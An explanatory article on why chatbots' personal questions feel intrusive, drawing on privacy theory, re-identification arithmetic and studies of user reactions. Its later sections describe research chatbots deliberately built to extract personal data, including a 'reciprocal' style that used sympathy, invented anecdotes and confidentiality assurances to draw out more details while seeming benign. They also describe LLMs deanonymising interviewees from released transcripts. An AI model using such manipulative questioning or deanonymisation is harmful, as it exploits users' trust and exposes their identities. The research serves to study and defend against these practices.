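# Intrusive questioning by chatbots: how requests for personal details make users uneasy, and how far such questions should go

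## What does it mean for a chatbot's questions to be intrusive?

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. Chatbots ask questions as well as answer them, and some of their questions concern the user's own life. Such a question becomes intrusive when the user judges that it goes further into private matters than the situation warrants. Researchers call this judgement perceived intrusiveness.

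In an invented case, a woman tells a health chatbot that her lower back aches by mid-afternoon. The chatbot asks what she does, and she replies that she manages payroll and sits for most of the day. It asks which company she works for, and she gives the name, slightly puzzled. When it asks which office, she types the name of a town where she has never worked, reads the chatbot's advice on chairs and stretching, and closes the window.

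The opening question invites self-disclosure, which means telling another party something about oneself. Self-disclosure has breadth, the range of subjects it covers, and depth, how intimate or detailed it is. "Which company?" and "Which office?" are probes, follow-up questions about the answer she has just given. Probing depth is the number of successive probes on one subject and how specific the requested details are. Here there are two probes, and the second is narrower than the first. Moving from a mild question to more specific ones is escalation. The company and the office are also identifying details, facts that narrow down who someone is, alone or combined with other facts. The chatbot gives no justification, since it never states why it is asking or what will happen to her answers.

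Chatbots ask questions for different reasons in different settings. A survey chatbot asks follow-up questions because researchers learn little from one-line answers. Clinics and insurers can use a chatbot instead of an intake form to question new patients or customers. A shopping chatbot asks about taste and budget before it recommends a product. Companion chatbots ask about the user's day much as a friend would, and a chatbot that gives medical, legal or financial advice needs some facts of the case. The question "Which office?" would be routine on the intake form of a firm's occupational health service but is odd in a conversation about stretching exercises, and explaining why takes some theory.

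### Interrogation: the pressure to answer

In *A taxonomy of privacy* (2006), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove called privacy "a concept in disarray" and proposed to look instead at the specific activities that cause privacy problems. He sorted sixteen such activities into four groups, one of which, information collection, includes surveillance and interrogation. Seton Hall Law School's chart of the categories, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, defines interrogation as questioning or probing for personal information, and gives the example of an interviewer asking a job applicant about marital status.

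Solove argues that part of the harm comes from being asked. In a passage that Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces, he writes that interrogation can create discomfort "even if the information is barely disseminated". He also counts the fear of losing a job offer, or of other people's disapproval, as compulsion, even when nobody makes a threat.

That second condition is hard to apply to the payroll manager, who can close the window whenever she likes and eventually does. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, apply Solove's category to chatbots and stress the role of power. They suggest that users may feel compelled to answer unwanted questions, or to continue the conversation, because of the nature of the technology. Interrogation also came up in their interviews with chatbot users. The back-pain case might involve such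 pressure because the advice comes after the questions, so she seems to lose the advice if she doesn't answer. A direct question in a conversation also calls for a reply more strongly than an empty box on a form does. The pressure is still mild, but it would be much greater if the chatbot handled claims for sick pay and she could not proceed without answering.

Records of AI incidents contain little about intrusive questioning. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, used Solove's list as a baseline to review 321 documented privacy incidents involving AI products. They found none that involved interrogation, but thought chatbots could lead to it. Finding none is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the cases came from a database that journalism professionals curate, and journalists don't report on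 someone who types a false town and closes the window.

Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, object that the taxonomy rests on social recognition. They argue that privacy law has therefore become the study of whatever courts or scholars happen to discuss as privacy, with no account of what distinguishes a privacy violation from other harms. Solove (2026) has replied by defending his view that privacy is many different things that share family resemblances. Whoever is right about the law, the objection applies to chatbots' questions. Calling a question "interrogation" tells us that people mind it, and pressure partly explains why, but the payroll manager was under the same slight pressure when asked "What do you do?" and did not mind.

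### Contextual integrity: the norms of the setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that the gathering and spreading of information should be appropriate to the context and obey its norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates what Nissenbaum calls norms of appropriateness with a visit to the doctor, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

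Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things that must be specified to check a flow of information against the norms: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "as the law requires". In the invented exchange, the payroll manager is both subject and sender, and the recipient is the company that runs the chatbot. As far as she can tell, the terms are that she gives facts in return for advice about her back. Only the type of information changes over the three questions, from her occupation, which bears on back pain, to her employer and workplace, which do not.

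Changing one of the other values can reverse the verdict. If the recipient is her employer's occupational health service, which needs to know where to send someone to look at her chair, "Which office?" is an ordinary question. If the questions stay the same but the terms change so that the company sells her answers to advertisers, even "What do you do?" leads to an inappropriate flow of information, although the conversation would feel the same to her. This is why Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, thinks attempts to reduce privacy to one class of "sensitive" information are bound to fail. A list of forbidden questions would fail for the same reason.

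Nissenbaum also distinguishes privacy from secrecy and from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under contextual integrity, collecting data is not wrong in itself. Her practical objection to minimisation is that the collector gets to state the purpose. If a company says it wants workplace health statistics, a question about the user's office then counts as necessary.

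On this theory, surprise, annoyance and indignation are signs that someone has broken an informational norm, so the payroll manager's puzzlement at "Which company?" counts as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a norm exists. Nissenbaum concedes that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life and that new technology creates flows nobody had imagined. For example, one user may treat a health chatbot as a kind of nurse and another as a search engine, and they will expect different questions from it. Where norms are missing or challenged, she proposes comparing the new flow with the established one by considering who gains, who bears the risk, whether the result is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The last test is the most useful for chatbot questions. If "Which office?" drives people with back pain away before the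 chatbot has asked about numbness in the legs, the question has damaged the health advice they came for.

### Boundaries and the pace of disclosure

While contextual integrity describes rules that a society shares, communication privacy management describes the rules that individuals set for themselves. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed this theory in 1991. According to EBSCO's *Communication privacy management theory*, people see themselves as the owners of their private information and use personal privacy rules to control it. When they share it with a friend, a doctor or a corporation, that party becomes a co-owner, and the owners then need to agree on rules for what may happen to the information. If they can't agree, or a co-owner breaks the rules, the result is conflict, which Petronio calls boundary turbulence.

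The payroll manager's rules evidently let a stranger know her occupation. She reluctantly relaxed them to name her employer, but drew the line at the office. Naming the company made the chatbot's operator a co-owner of that fact, yet they negotiated no terms. She does not know whether anyone will read it or how long the operator will keep it. A person asking the same thing across a desk would probably have seen her hesitate and either explained or dropped the subject. A text chatbot has only her typed words to go on, so she would have to state her objection, and lying is easier. The theory also allows for a delayed reaction. She might feel little during the conversation but be angry a month later, when an advertisement for office chairs mentions her employer.

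Montgomery College's *Communication Privacy Management Theory* traces Petronio's boundary to the psychologist Irwin Altman, who described privacy as a process of opening and closing oneself to others. Altman and Dalmas Taylor's 1973 social penetration theory holds that communication moves from shallow to intimate matters as a relationship develops. The theory is usually illustrated with an onion. People let others through the outer layers first, then continue or stop depending partly on how they think the other person responds.

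On this theory, the three questions came too fast. A colleague might learn the payroll manager's job, employer and building over several weeks without seeming nosy, but the chatbot asked for all three in the first minute of their conversation. The theory suggests that a companion chatbot that has talked with someone for months could ask things that a one-off health chatbot could not, and that mild questions should come before personal ones. Researchers have tested the prediction about question order in experiments.

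The theory fits chatbots imperfectly, though. Altman and Taylor were describing relationships in which both parties reveal themselves, and a chatbot has no employer or office of its own to mention in return. The onion's layers also represent degrees of intimacy, and an office address is not intimate, since thousands of people may walk past it every day. The payroll manager hesitates because the address, added to her job and her company, helps identify her. Someone could tell a chatbot about a failing marriage and refuse to tell it where she works without being inconsistent.

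### Measuring perceived intrusiveness

Researchers can find out whether questions felt intrusive most directly by asking users after the conversation. Users rate statements such as "The chatbot asked for too much data" or "The questions were too personal", often from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Researchers can also count how many users decline a question, how many give false answers and how many abandon the conversation (called drop-out or break-off in survey research).

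These are different things, and one can change without the others. Only people who reach the end give ratings. Suppose 100 people have the payroll manager's conversation, and 30 of them leave when asked "Which company?" Those 30 would have rated its intrusiveness 6 out of 7. The other 70 finish and rate it 3. The recorded average is 3.0, but it would have been 3.9 if everyone had given a rating. A ruder chatbot might get a lower (better) score if it drove out even more of the annoyed users.

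Behaviour is no more reliable as a measure of intrusiveness. A user may skip "Which office?" because she works from home and has no answer, or leave because her bus has come. False answers are even harder to deal with, because researchers usually cannot detect them unless they already have the true ones. In the log, the payroll manager's invented town looks like cooperation because she supplied everything the chatbot asked for. People also answer questions they resent, out of politeness or because they want what comes afterwards, and then only the rating shows the resentment.

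The wording of a scale also matters. "I worry about my privacy online" measures a person's general attitude, while "this chatbot asked for too much" measures a judgement about one conversation. A person who worries about privacy may have no complaint about a particular chatbot. Census takers have long had to consider the difference between people's attitudes and their behaviour. The US Census Bureau (2002) reviewed research on privacy attitudes and found mixed results, but concluded that a substantial number of people were concerned about privacy and confidentiality. The review separately examined how such concern might affect nonresponse and data quality.

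A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore be interpreted in more than one way. A low refusal rate, for example, could mean that users are content to answer or that they are lying. More informative studies record both ratings and behaviour, ask for each rating soon after the question it concerns, and follow up with the people who left.

### Discomfort, disclosure and risk

The disagreement between measures reflects a larger confusion between how a question feels, how much the user discloses, and what harm the disclosure could do. The legal scholar Ryan Calo (2021), in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, sorts most privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being watched, including the anxiety or embarrassment it causes. Objective harm is the use of information about a person against them, and either kind of harm can occur without the other.

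*Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study* (Mooradian, 2024) describes a fictional adviser, iSoph, that gathers data about its user from forms, cameras and everything on her computer. iSoph shares nothing with its developer or anyone else, and the user is certain of this. Mooradian argues that she could still feel uneasy and inhibited, as she would if watched through a one-way mirror, because fluent conversation sets off social reactions even in people who know they are dealing with software. This thought experiment is not evidence of how often such unease occurs, but it does show that better security alone need not make a question feel acceptable.

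The opposite case, in which risky questions cause no unease, is probably more worrying for a designer. A warm, unhurried companion chatbot may collect a user's job, employer, town and medical history over a month without causing any discomfort, and it will score well on every intrusiveness scale. Solove calls the danger aggregation, meaning that facts that reveal little one at a time form a portrait of the person when combined. How much harm follows depends on factors such as who holds the answers, how long they keep them and whether the store is secure, none of which the user can sense in conversation.

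The number of facts a user discloses is also a poor guide to risk. A user might talk for an hour about her taste in films without giving away who she is, whereas "payroll manager", a company and an office may together identify one person. That is why lying gave the payroll manager some protection. Unless the operator already had her name from an account, its record now describes somebody else or nobody, though its statistics still count her as a user who answered every question.

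## Why can a question about someone's job be sensitive?

The payroll manager readily told the health chatbot her occupation, and most people would probably have done the same. A job title is among the details people most often give to chatbots built to collect personal data, and survey researchers have used occupation as a topic for follow-up questions. In *Putting Privacy into Perspective* (2019), Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues asked 601 German internet users to rate the sensitivity of 40 kinds of data from 1 (not sensitive at all) to 6 (very sensitive). Occupation averaged 2.85, below zip code (3.13) and far below medical history (4.60) and financial account numbers (5.55). In *An Investigation Into the Sensitivity of Personal Information and Implications for Disclosure* (2022), Belen-Saglam, Nurse and Hodges used the same scale with 491 British adults. Occupation again rated low, close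 to marital status, while income level was in the highly sensitive group.

Yet the payroll manager balked two questions later, when the chatbot was still asking about her work. Part of the explanation is how relevant a question is to the setting, as contextual integrity would predict. *Sensitivity of Personal Data Items in Different Online Contexts*, a survey of 1,200 people in the UK, found that users seldom rate data as sensitive if they think a service needs it to work. When Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be disclosing various facts in a health or finance setting, the setting affected their comfort nearly ten times as much as any other factor measured.

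Answers about occupation can also vary widely in precision. The German respondents rated "occupation" without any context, so they were probably imagining one or two words on a form, such as "payroll manager". An answer like "payroll manager at this company, in this office" is closer to a home address, which they rated 4.61.

### From sector to employer

The US government's *Standard Occupational Classification* sorts jobs into 867 detailed occupations within 23 major groups. A "criminal law professor", an example on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' page about the system, belongs to one detailed occupation, but a "painter" could be an artist, a decorator or the operator of a spraying machine. A chatbot that receives the answer "painter" therefore has some reason to ask another question.

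Occupations also differ enormously in size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 3.9 million fast food and counter workers in May 2025 and 310 farm labor contractors, excluding the self-employed. Answering "What do you do?" therefore makes a person much easier to identify when few others share their job.

A simple formula estimates how far a set of answers narrows the field:

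expected group size = population × share₁ × share₂ × share₃ …

Each share is the proportion of people who have the trait. Privacy researchers often convert this share into bits of identification, with an answer supplying −log₂(share) bits. An answer that half the population could give supplies one bit, and one that an eighth could give supplies three. Singling out one of the 155 million employees in the US count takes about 27.2 bits.

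A hypothetical 53-year-old microbiologist tells a chatbot about her work one detail at a time. The first four counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The shares for her employer and age group are illustrative.

| What she has said so far | Share of the previous group | People left | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is an employee in the US | – | 155,495,730 | – |
| She works in life, physical or social science | 0.95% | 1,473,260 | 6.7 |
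| She is a biological scientist | 8.6% | 126,740 | 3.5 |
| She is a microbiologist | 14.9% | 18,940 | 2.7 |
| She works for one named company (illustrative) | 0.5% | 95 | 7.6 |
| She is between 50 and 54 (illustrative) | 10% | 9 | 3.3 |

Her answers supply about 24 of the 27.2 bits. The company's name adds more than any other answer, and more than the two steps from "science" to "microbiologist" combined. If the company has five sites of equal size, her answer to "Which office?" would leave about two people.

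Each share in the table is a share of the people left after the previous step, such as the company's share of all microbiologists. An outsider rarely knows that figure and would have to use the company's share of all employees instead. Unlike the table's method, multiplying such population-wide shares assumes that the traits are independent, so that microbiologists are no more likely than anyone else to work there. If the company employs one in every 10,000 US workers, multiplying the shares gives 1.9 microbiologists on its staff and 0.2 in her age band. But because the company makes vaccines, it employs 95 microbiologists, about nine of them her age.

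When traits go together like this, the real group is larger than the formula predicts and each further answer gives away less. In the Bureau's figures, for example, general hospitals employ 56% of registered nurses, so a nurse who adds that she works in one gives away less than one bit. The Bureau also reports that construction and extraction workers hold 4.1% of jobs nationally but 14.8% in Midland, Texas, so "I work in construction" gives away 2.8 bits instead of 4.6 if the person is already known to work in Midland. When a combination is unusual, the real group is smaller than the formula predicts and the answer gives away more. A chain of hair salons may employ exactly one microbiologist, even if it is so large that the formula predicts several.

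In the best-known result on combining facts, Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Someone who has narrowed a person down to one of nine still needs a staff list or some other record to find a name. But a colleague who read the microbiologist's conversation might need only one more remark to work out who wrote it.

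### What people guess from a job

A job is also sensitive because of what others infer from it. Occupation is a fair guide to income, which the British respondents considered highly sensitive, though they considered occupation itself hardly sensitive at all. In the US, cardiologists earn $454,940 a year on average and fast food workers $32,150. Knowing where someone works makes the estimate more accurate, since registered nurses average about $77,000 in Alabama and $150,280 in California.

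Strangers also guess at class, education and sometimes immigration status from a job title. Some visas tie a foreign worker to one employer, so a job and a company name together may lead someone to guess that the person's right to stay depends on keeping the job, which can harm the person even if the guess is wrong.

European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion and trade-union membership. Occupation is not among them, but Schomakers and colleagues note an exception for people who work for a union or for a religious or philosophical institution, whose jobs indicate their membership or beliefs. Yet union membership did not rate as very sensitive in the British survey. Schomakers and colleagues attribute such gaps between the law and public opinion to their use of averages. Most people face no discrimination for their religion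 or politics, so they have little reason to worry about disclosing them. The same problem applies to occupation's average rating of 2.85, because a few anxious answers would barely change it.

Some of those anxious answers would come from people who find the question itself painful. "What do you do?" assumes that the person has a job. Someone who recently lost theirs has to say so, change the subject or lie. A sex worker may expect contempt, and an undercover police officer may be obliged to lie. When Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked an open question about what makes information sensitive, 31 responses mentioned embarrassment, 17 discrimination, 15 judgement by others and 12 harm to a career. The respondents were discussing personal information in general, but revealing one's job can have any of these effects.

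In the same study's health scenarios, where users could remain anonymous, people asked to imagine the conversation said they would be more comfortable telling a human their occupation than telling a chatbot. The researchers suggest that patients may want to explain what their work involves from day to day. This is a guess, but it would make sense for the payroll manager, since a listener could learn little from her job title about how long she sits or what kind of chair she has.

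Naming an employer also creates a risk of reprisal. Suppose the payroll manager had added that her back hurts because her boss refuses to buy decent chairs. Her boss could trace the complaint to her if the conversation leaked, because it would also include her job, company and office.

### Guessing a job from ordinary remarks

A user who refuses to state her job may still reveal it, because LLMs can infer occupation, age, income and other traits from text about something else. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people anticipate such inferences. Each of 240 US adults read four short comments, each of which allowed an LLM to infer one of eight traits. The participants rated how likely it was that an LLM could infer each trait, then tried to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference.

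Participants did only slightly better than chance overall at recognising when a comment gave away personal details, and they did worst on occupation. The risk was recognised by 67% when a comment revealed the writer's location but by only 21% when it revealed an occupation, where random answers would have been right 40% of the time. In one comment about turning 30, the writer mentioned that people now respected "me driving them around more", and an LLM inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. One participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which left the clue in place.

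Only 28% of the participants' rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites using the same simple instruction. Most participants paraphrased, which usually preserved the clue. Replacing a specific term with a general one worked more often. After learning what an LLM could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four of their comments, and 28% were not concerned about any.

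The researchers chose synthetic comments that each contained an inferable trait, so the results measure how well people anticipate inference, not how often it succeeds in everyday conversation. The participants also had little at stake, since the comments described somebody else. Even so, the result for occupation matters for chatbots, because someone who declines to say what she does may still hint at it by complaining about the rush before payday. Counting only the direct questions a chatbot asks will therefore underestimate what its operator could learn.

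This may be why people are stricter about a whole conversation than about the individual facts in it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that more than 80% of survey respondents rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

### Identifying people from interviews about their work

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which its chatbot had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 that mentioned a publication, and used LLMs with web search to link six of them to specific works. Some of these works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. In several cases the scientist gave enough detail to make the project recognisable only after the chatbot asked follow-up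 questions.

In the interviews, Li found scientists saying things that could hurt them, such as doubting their own technical skills, criticising collaborators or describing uses of AI that might break an institution's or a journal's rules. Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. That advice is hard to follow when the interviewer keeps asking for more about a project, and harder still if people are as poor at spotting clues as Wang and colleagues found.

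Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but warned that they could not fully verify the matches. Both studies had selected interviews in which scientists discussed past research, which makes six out of 24 and nine out of 33 less alarming than they sound. The results are about 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists.

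The newest attempt, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), covers all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs. Wen and Li also had no list of true names to check against, so they generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people whose identities they knew. The five strongest model configurations each named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. This rate does not apply to the general public, because everyone in the set had already disclosed their identity on Reddit and had a web page to find.

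Counting only the names they gave with high confidence, the models identified on average 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the gap to public records, because a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The risk therefore depends on more than group size, and the payroll manager may be safer than a professor in an equally small group because fewer web pages describe her work. A wrong match can also do harm, since somebody else may be blamed for remarks they never made.

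Removing names gave little protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names, places and organisations in 143 synthetic interviews that at least one configuration had already solved. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them, because ordinary phrases contained clues, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. The payroll manager did much the same when she typed the wrong town. This would not have protected her reliably, because several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still chose the person who fitted the remaining details.

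## What makes people feel interrogated by a chatbot?

The payroll manager typed a false town because she felt a question went too far. People have done the same with real chatbots, and researchers who kept the transcripts can see what the chatbot had just asked. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, published in 2025, in which researchers designed some of the chatbots to pry. In a small set of interviews two years earlier, people made similar complaints.

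### Early complaints

In March and April 2023, Gumusel and colleagues recruited 13 unpaid volunteers with flyers around universities in the American Midwest. Each volunteer picked a personal topic, such as health or family, and discussed it for 15 minutes with BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Meta, and for another 15 with ChatGPT. The researchers then interviewed each volunteer. ChatGPT waited for the user to begin, but BlenderBot started conversations itself and asked about the user's life.

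One older student found it "strange that the computer is requesting information from me". A privacy lawyer discussing his hobbies said BlenderBot tried to get him to have coffee, asked where he was, and assumed he played the guitar. He was only mildly annoyed, but said he would have found it creepy if he hadn't known how such systems worked. When another man wanted help asking his boss for a raise, BlenderBot assured him that his secret was safe and asked for an email address and password. He felt watched, worried that the chatbot might call his boss, and held back after that.

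The volunteers also described what they would not tell a chatbot. One said they would never give a phone number, a full name or relatives' names, and left out most of the family background when asking how to deal with some aunts.

A sample of 13 people is too small to show how common such reactions are. Gumusel and colleagues write that "many" participants disliked the probing questions but give no count. The interviewers also asked directly whether the chatbots tried to collect information the person was uncomfortable sharing, which encourages people to say yes. BlenderBot was also clumsy, even for a chatbot in 2023. It invented stories about itself, including one about its parents' divorce, and 11 of the 13 participants described it as a strange quasi-human.

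### A trial of four questioning styles

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could build a chatbot that extracts personal details from its users. They combined four questioning styles with three freely downloadable language models to make 12 chatbots, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

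The benign chatbot chatted without instructions to collect personal information. The direct one openly asked for it at every turn. The help-first chatbot was meant to deal with the user's request and then ask. The reciprocal chatbot was meant to do the same, but it also expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that their answers were confidential.

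The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and earned $4 for about 20 minutes. They chose their own topics and knew only that the study concerned their experience of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let anyone withdraw. The researchers excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, for failing attention checks, hardly interacting with the chatbot or giving uniform answers to the questionnaire. That left 502, or about 125 for each style.

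The researchers measured disclosure with a language model designed to extract facts from text. It searched every conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and counted what it found. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 conversations by hand (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Participants also rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on privacy risk, trust, whether it had asked for too much, and whether its questions were relevant and justified. They then reported whether they had given false or incomplete answers.

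| Style | Personal details collected | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Verified cases of false answers (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, mostly close to none | No figure given | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | None reported | 4 |
| Help-first | Most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Direct | Most, level with help-first | 33.6% | 16 |

The direct and help-first chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the reciprocal one, and did not differ significantly from each other. The reciprocal chatbot's advantage was that it collected far more than an ordinary chatbot while seeming almost as harmless. The paper's abstract calls the reciprocal strategies the most effective, which is easy to misread as meaning that they collected the most information. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and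 job title.

Compared with users of the benign and reciprocal chatbots, users of the direct and help-first ones found the questions more excessive, less relevant and less justified, and saw a greater risk to their privacy. Ratings of trust varied less. Participants trusted the direct chatbot less than either the benign or the reciprocal one, but trust in the help-first chatbot was significantly lower only when compared with the benign one. The researchers found no significant difference in trust, relevance or justification between the reciprocal and benign chatbots, but they had planned the trial to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small difference.

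The three prying styles asked for personal information about equally often, so the number of requests does not explain why one of them felt so much better. The reason must be how or when the chatbot asked, but the trial cannot narrow it down much further. The reciprocal chatbot was more sympathetic, promised confidentiality and kept closer to the subject, and any of these might have made the difference. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they shared more with a chatbot that seemed empathic. The trial is also not a clean test of helping first, because 54.1% of the direct chatbots helped first without being told to.

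The discomfort figures also need care, because they rely on researchers' readings of what people wrote. They amount to roughly 42 conversations with the direct chatbot and 24 with the help-first one. Most people did not complain about even the bluntest questioning, though some may have minded without saying so. The reciprocal chatbot's figure of zero is doubtful, and depends on whether irritation counts as discomfort. Zhan and colleagues report that nobody expressed discomfort with it, yet they also mention a few users who found its stories unsettling, and quote one who told it "You don't need it. You're just an AI".

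### What the chatbot had just done

The quoted conversations show the circumstances in which people objected. Zhan and colleagues did not vary these circumstances one at a time, so the circumstances are likely triggers rather than proven causes.

In several conversations, the direct chatbot drilled down by asking where the user lived and then asking for the specific city or area. This was the questioning that led one participant to say afterwards, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another refused on the spot, replying, "Neither city nor region." People often choose how precisely to say where they live, and someone who names only a region may have done so on purpose. Asking for the exact area treats that choice as a mistake. It also means asking for a much more identifying detail, as "Which office?" did in the payroll manager's case.

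Some questions had nothing to do with the user's request. After people said where they were from, a chatbot might ask their gender and whether they were students, "if you don't mind me asking". The polite phrase marks the question as personal but gives no reason for it. A doctor who asks a patient's age rarely needs to explain because the patient can guess why it matters, but these users could see no reason for the chatbot's questions.

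Abrupt changes of subject could unsettle even people who had been talking freely. One participant was discussing relationships with siblings and had already mentioned names, addresses, occupations and childhood memories when the help-first chatbot suddenly asked for contact information. The participant felt "odd and distracted by this", even though names and addresses together identify people at least as well as a phone number does. Unlike the request, those details had come up as part of a story.

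In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 11 scenarios to 34 regular or occasional chatbot users, all under 30. In one, a casual conversation has slowed down and the user is giving short, neutral replies when the chatbot asks whether it may ask something personal. Many found this unsettling, and one called it snooping. Another had become wary of such questions after a chatbot asked about their boss during a conversation about careers. A 26-year-old engineer said the question crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but he did not call it manipulative, and he said a personal question could be fun if he was chatting for fun.

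The scenario came from real complaints. Lee and colleagues had found no interrogation in their review of AI incidents. But Shi and colleagues coded 482 incidents involving chatbots or LLMs and made unprompted personal questions a separate category. Their examples included a forum post about a chatbot that asked if it could ask a question, then probed about names, relationships or mental health.

The largest model in Zhan and colleagues' trial was especially likely to ask several questions at once. One participant, who was having no luck finding a job, mentioned liking video games. The chatbot asked what kind of games, whether the participant played casually or seriously, and whether they had considered freelancing or part-time remote work. "Most people just ask one question at a time," the participant replied. None of these questions is especially private. People who used the largest model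 were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they did not consider it riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller models. The questions seem to have tired people more than they alarmed them.

A chatbot may ask several questions at once even when told to ask one at a time. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues gave that instruction to a voice chatbot that interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. Of the 230 turns in which it asked anything, 28.7% contained two or more questions. The students often answered only the first, so the researchers lost information. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a user of a chatbot that interviews people about dementia symptoms wanted it to break up questions that came two or three at a time.

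Perhaps the most instructive failure in the trial happened because a chatbot asked questions before helping. A participant told it that they were thinking of changing jobs, felt confused, and wanted suggestions. It asked what made them uncertain, and they explained that they loved the work but felt awkward around their colleagues and were badly paid. The chatbot then asked what had happened with the colleagues, asked the participant to say more about themselves, and asked for their name and age.

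The participant could see how some of this might help with the colleagues and was willing to go along with it. But they had wanted advice on applying for jobs, and had expected questions about their skills, "not my name and age". They ended up repeating their original request to return the chatbot to it. The researchers had set up this help-first chatbot to answer before asking questions, but it still made the user wait. Other participants who felt that the direct and help-first chatbots asked for too much also generally preferred follow-up questions to come after the chatbot had dealt with their main concern.

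Helping first also relieves the pressure to answer, since a user who already has the advice can ignore a question without losing anything. A chatbot that follows this principle can still ask questions before it answers, as long as it asks only what the answer depends on. Asking about skills at the start would have been reasonable, for example, because no one can give useful career advice without knowing them.

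### Vague and false answers as self-defence

Many of Zhan and colleagues' participants protected their privacy without refusing outright to answer. Some openly withheld their real names. One gave his name as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and others asked the chatbot to call them Knight or Anonymous. More often, participants gave truthful but imprecise answers, saying that they came from Europe but preferred not to name the country, that they were between 21 and 25, or that they lived in a small city.

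A vague answer can be a good compromise. A five-year age band fits about five times as many people as an exact age, and a career adviser rarely needs anything more precise. An openly invented name is also harmless to an honest operator, because nobody will mistake it for real data. Participants who gave such answers were in effect negotiating how much to disclose, as communication privacy management would expect, and a chatbot that accepted "a small city" would have kept the conversation going.

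Concealed lies are harder to study, but Prolific already had some of the participants' real details on record. The researchers randomly picked 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. They could check only a few demographic facts, such as age, gender and country, and only where these had come up in conversation. Of the people they could check, 40 of the 41 who admitted lying had lied, and 17 of the 20 who claimed to be truthful had told the truth. People's reports of their own lying were therefore right in 57 of 61 cases, or 93%.

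The direct and help-first chatbots together accounted for 33 of the 40 verified cases. The reciprocal chatbot accounted for only four, even though it requested personal information about as often as they did. The benign chatbot accounted for three, but its low count is less informative because it rarely asked for anything a person might want to lie about.

Oddly, people lied to the chatbot about facts they had already given to Prolific, where the researchers could look them up. They may not have thought of that, or may have seen the chatbot as a separate party. Either way, lying would have done little to hide them from the researchers. The lies seem more like a reaction to how the chatbot asked, which fits the difference between styles.

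These lies also affect the main result. The software that counted personal details could detect an age or a country in the text but couldn't check whether it was true. The direct and help-first chatbots' lead over the reciprocal one must therefore be smaller when only true details are counted, though the published figures don't show by how much. An operator who judged its questions by the number of answers would favour the style that drew the most false ones. A check against Prolific's records would not have caught the payroll manager, since they don't include the town where someone works.

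### Why a form collected so much less

Zhan and colleagues also asked for personal details without a conversation, by showing 50 more people a web form that offered a better, more personalised chat in return. The form had 14 specific fields, including city, income level and religion, and ended with an open question. Only 12 people (24%) entered anything. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

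In the trial, 39 of the 40 people who talked to the help-first chatbot and 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal one disclosed something personal. These were the chatbots chosen for comparison, and both ran on the largest model. The conversations also went deeper than the form, whose open question drew three answers, about country music, travel, and family and books. When a chatbot asked a participant who wanted honeymoon advice how the couple had met, the participant replied that they had been 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

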